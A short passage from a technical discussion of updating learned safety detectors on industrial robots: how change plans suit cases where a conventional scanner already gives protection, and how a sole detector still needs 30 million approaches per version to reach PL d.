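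Even good results in surgery would transfer only partly to industrial robots, since a surgeon usually controls the robot and watches what it does. A change plan seems most useful where a conventional scanner already provides the protection and the learned detector adds to it. The supplier can then correct a weakness within months, and a bad update mostly causes false stops. Where the detector is the only protection, the plan can organise the evidence, but each new version would still need the 30 million approaches to meet PL d.
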